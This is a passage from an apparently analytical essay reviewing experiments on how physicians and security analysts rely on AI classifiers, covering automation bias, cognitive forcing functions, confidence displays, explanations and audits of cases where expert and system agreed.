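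Whether the AI went first made no significant difference to final accuracy, but it seemed to affect deference. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu describes this as a form of automation bias. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports a suggestion that users give a hypothesis before the AI points out other possible conditions.

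The 19-point figure is shaky because it represents about four people, as the 153 physicians were split into eight groups. The measure of deference also depends on how hard the task is. Physicians working alone named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time, so one who ignored the AI completely would still have about a 70% to 80% chance of missing all of the two or three images the AI usually got wrong, and could easily count as deferential. This low starting accuracy also weakens the finding that physicians resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy had little room to fall.

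In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found that people making their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice didn't help when the system broke down. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with AI advice but no explanations. They had read that the system was 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

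Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered before seeing the AI's advice got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The researchers also mismatched the sounds and pictures in that block, so the AI's errors may not be the only cause. Among those who answered first, the accuracy of their unaided answers stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell. They seem to have wrongly doubted themselves rather than the system. Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

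Recording a judgement before seeing the classifier's answer isn't enough to catch an error that the expert and the classifier share. A dermatologist who writes "melanoma" for a harmless mole, then sees "melanoma" on the screen, has no disagreement to notice and will probably feel more confident. But the record shows which answers the dermatologist and the system reached separately, so someone else can check a sample of them later.

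### Prompts that make people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists or a pause before a diagnosis, interrupt a quick judgement and make a person think about the case. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and gave reasons for its suggested replacements.

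In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise. In the simpler designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The table shows how often participants chose each ingredient. The third row is calculated from the others.

| | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | 64% | 48% |
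| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% |
| AI right: chose the right ingredient | about 72% | about 67% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs improved calibration: the gap between how often participants followed right suggestions and how often they followed wrong ones grew from about 8 percentage points to 19. Overall accuracy barely changed, because participants also followed slightly fewer right suggestions. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people without AI help chose the right ingredient 49% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

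Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each alert would add an hour and 40 minutes to the day of an analyst who handles 200 alerts.

Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing measures failed in an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric risk. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had more success in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, although participants thought them more helpful. Asking both kinds of question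 may have been no better than asking neither. However, a written plan states its steps, so its assumptions are easier to question than those behind a heat map.

Asking experts why the output might be wrong could counter confirmation bias, since they may not look for such reasons unprompted. The evidence for this is weaker than it can seem. Ghosh and colleagues write that Buçinca and colleagues showed it to work, but none of the three forcing designs in the paper by Buçinca and colleagues asked for such reasons.

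The question could also backfire, because experts can think of objections even to right answers. If they rejected right and wrong outputs equally often, they would rely on the classifier less without being better calibrated. A more specific question might work better, for example asking a radiologist which other disease would produce the same shadow and what else on the X-ray would distinguish the two. The answer could expose a false confirmation, as long as the hospital also asked the question when the radiologist and the classifier agreed.

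Ha and Kim tested four debiasing conditions with three types of explanation and found that giving people information beforehand reduced their bias. Written explanations also produced more trust than visual ones, which isn't necessarily an improvement. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, wrong suggestions lowered lay people's accuracy by 21 points when they came with a written explanation and by about 15 points when they came with only a confidence figure.

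### Showing confidence and known limits

A classifier's confidence figures can help experts decide which outputs to doubt, but only if the figures are accurate, so that about 70% of the outputs marked 70% are right. Experts also have to use them. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study apparently didn't, since they trusted confident and uncertain outputs equally. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision-support system suggested the right diagnosis and 40% when it suggested a wrong one. The clinicians' confidence didn't follow the system's accuracy, and the system's developers now plan to show how certain each suggestion is.

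Cohen and colleagues tested showing people an AI system's probabilities on abstract visual puzzles, which need no professional knowledge. They divided 100 people into five groups and gave each person ten puzzles. The system was right on six and wrong on four for the groups that had its help. People who saw a probability for every possible answer recovered from 37.5% of the system's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. The differences between groups were not quite statistically significant. In a similar experiment with logic questions, people who saw probabilities were right 47% of the time, about the same as the 48.5% for people who saw only the system's answer.

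The researchers also calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the system's answer had been used whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, with people deciding the rest. They did this afterwards using the same participants' answers, so the approach still needs to be tested on new people.

Experts also need to know how to act on a probability. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose that security teams decide which alerts to investigate by comparing how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, as in MacCoun's rule for accepting a hypothesis. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating is a 1/11 chance of an attack, or about 9%. An alert with a 20% chance of being an attack is therefore worth investigating, even though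 20% might look reassuring.

Chowdhury and Tanvir report far lower losses with a display based on this rule, but no analysts took part. Their simulation assumes that analysts who see raw confidence figures investigate only alerts above 70%, while those who see the new display follow its advice. The result largely follows from those assumptions. They also propose a safeguard for uncertain alerts just below the threshold, but they define "uncertain" as a probability of 45% to 55%, so the safeguard never applies when the threshold is 9%.

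In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four displays. A counterfactual describes what would have changed the AI's recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats.

| Display | Right answers | Mental workload (0 to 100) | Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) |
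|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence, with a written reason on request | 82% | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The last column, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", measures how much people trusted the AI, not whether they trusted it at the right times. The paper doesn't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so it can't show whether calibration improved. Each accuracy figure comes from only 96 answers, half of them from students, and there was no group without explanations. One participant called counterfactuals "the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched my mental model". Checking the AI's logic against a mental model is still a test of plausibility, even if an analyst can try out several possibilities.

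Rajhans also recommends warning analysts about known limits, such as a type of device missing from the training data. The experiment didn't test such warnings, but they would at least help analysts avoid trusting the system on unfamiliar cases, though they can't reveal a new fault. Schlicker and colleagues' participants knew how accurate the system had been and what data its developers had used, and most still didn't notice when it broke down.

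### Can explanations calibrate trust?

Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, which requires no claim about how the system works inside. They argue that separate explanations of opaque models are the wrong way to keep trust in proportion. They distinguish trust, which can come from familiarity or a sense of understanding, from reliance based on consistent and verifiable performance.

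One of Cohen and colleagues' experiments shows why explanations can be misleading. Twenty-seven people first solved visual puzzles alone. They could then change their answers after seeing an AI system's answer, and again after seeing a heat map or a written explanation.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

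The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation raised only their confidence. They had already answered twice before seeing the explanation, so some may have used it mainly to reassure themselves.

The logic questions gave a very different result. Eighty people answered questions from a law school admission test, with an AI system that was right on six out of ten. Those who saw its written explanations followed 89% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its errors. Those who saw only its answers followed 62.5% and recovered from 27.5%. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with explanations and 48.5% without. (The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, so one of them may be a copying error.)

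The difference probably lies in what people could check. People can check a written argument about a logic question against the question step by step, and a bad step is a reason to reject the answer. This works even if the system reached its answer some other way, so it helps people judge the answer but not the system. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. A heat map over the lungs saves little effort for a radiologist, who still has to examine them.

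Explanations that point out recognized signs of disease may be more useful. In Chanda and colleagues' study, such explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses but didn't significantly improve accuracy. A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a small improvement among 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

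The wider evidence is also mixed. Strong and colleagues reviewed 53 healthcare studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits and 22 reported problems such as extra mental effort or overreliance, so at least seven reported both. Explanations may therefore help people judge individual answers, but they seem to help most when people can check them against the case itself.

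### Outcomes, and the cases where everyone agreed

Experts can learn how often a classifier is right from outcomes such as biopsy results or completed security investigations. A hospital could regularly show each radiologist their unaided accuracy and how often they switched to the classifier's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. Knowing their unaided accuracy might have helped the participants who judged heart sounds first, because they lost confidence in their unaided answers even though those answers were as accurate as before.

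Outcomes are often missing for the cases that could reveal a false confirmation. If a dermatologist and a classifier both call a melanoma harmless, nobody takes a biopsy. Likewise, nobody investigates an alert that the system rated as harmless and the analyst closed. Records based only on known outcomes can therefore make agreement look more reliable than it is.

To correct for this, a hospital can recheck a random sample of cases in which expert and system agreed, including those they both judged harmless. This would also catch some errors that experts missed because they had stopped checking a reliable system closely. In the skin lesion data, 15% of the agreements were on a wrong diagnosis, so a random sample of 20 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% were wrong, the chance would be 18%, and the hospital would need to recheck about 300 cases for a 95% chance of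 finding one.

Hospitals can also spot a failing system sooner than individual physicians. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to monitor performance than physicians treating patients under time pressure. A physician who expects one error in ten cases and sees four might attribute this to bad luck, but a hospital that pools 200 cases, expects 20 errors and finds 80 can be sure something is wrong.

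None of these experiments tested outcome feedback or audits over weeks of ordinary work, so how much either would improve experts' calibration is unclear. Both also take up experts' time, and the quality of an audit depends on who does the checking. A second dermatologist who sees the agreed diagnosis may accept it, and one who doesn't see it may still make the same mistake. Where possible, audits should use evidence other than another opinion of the same image, such as a biopsy or a follow-up examination months later.
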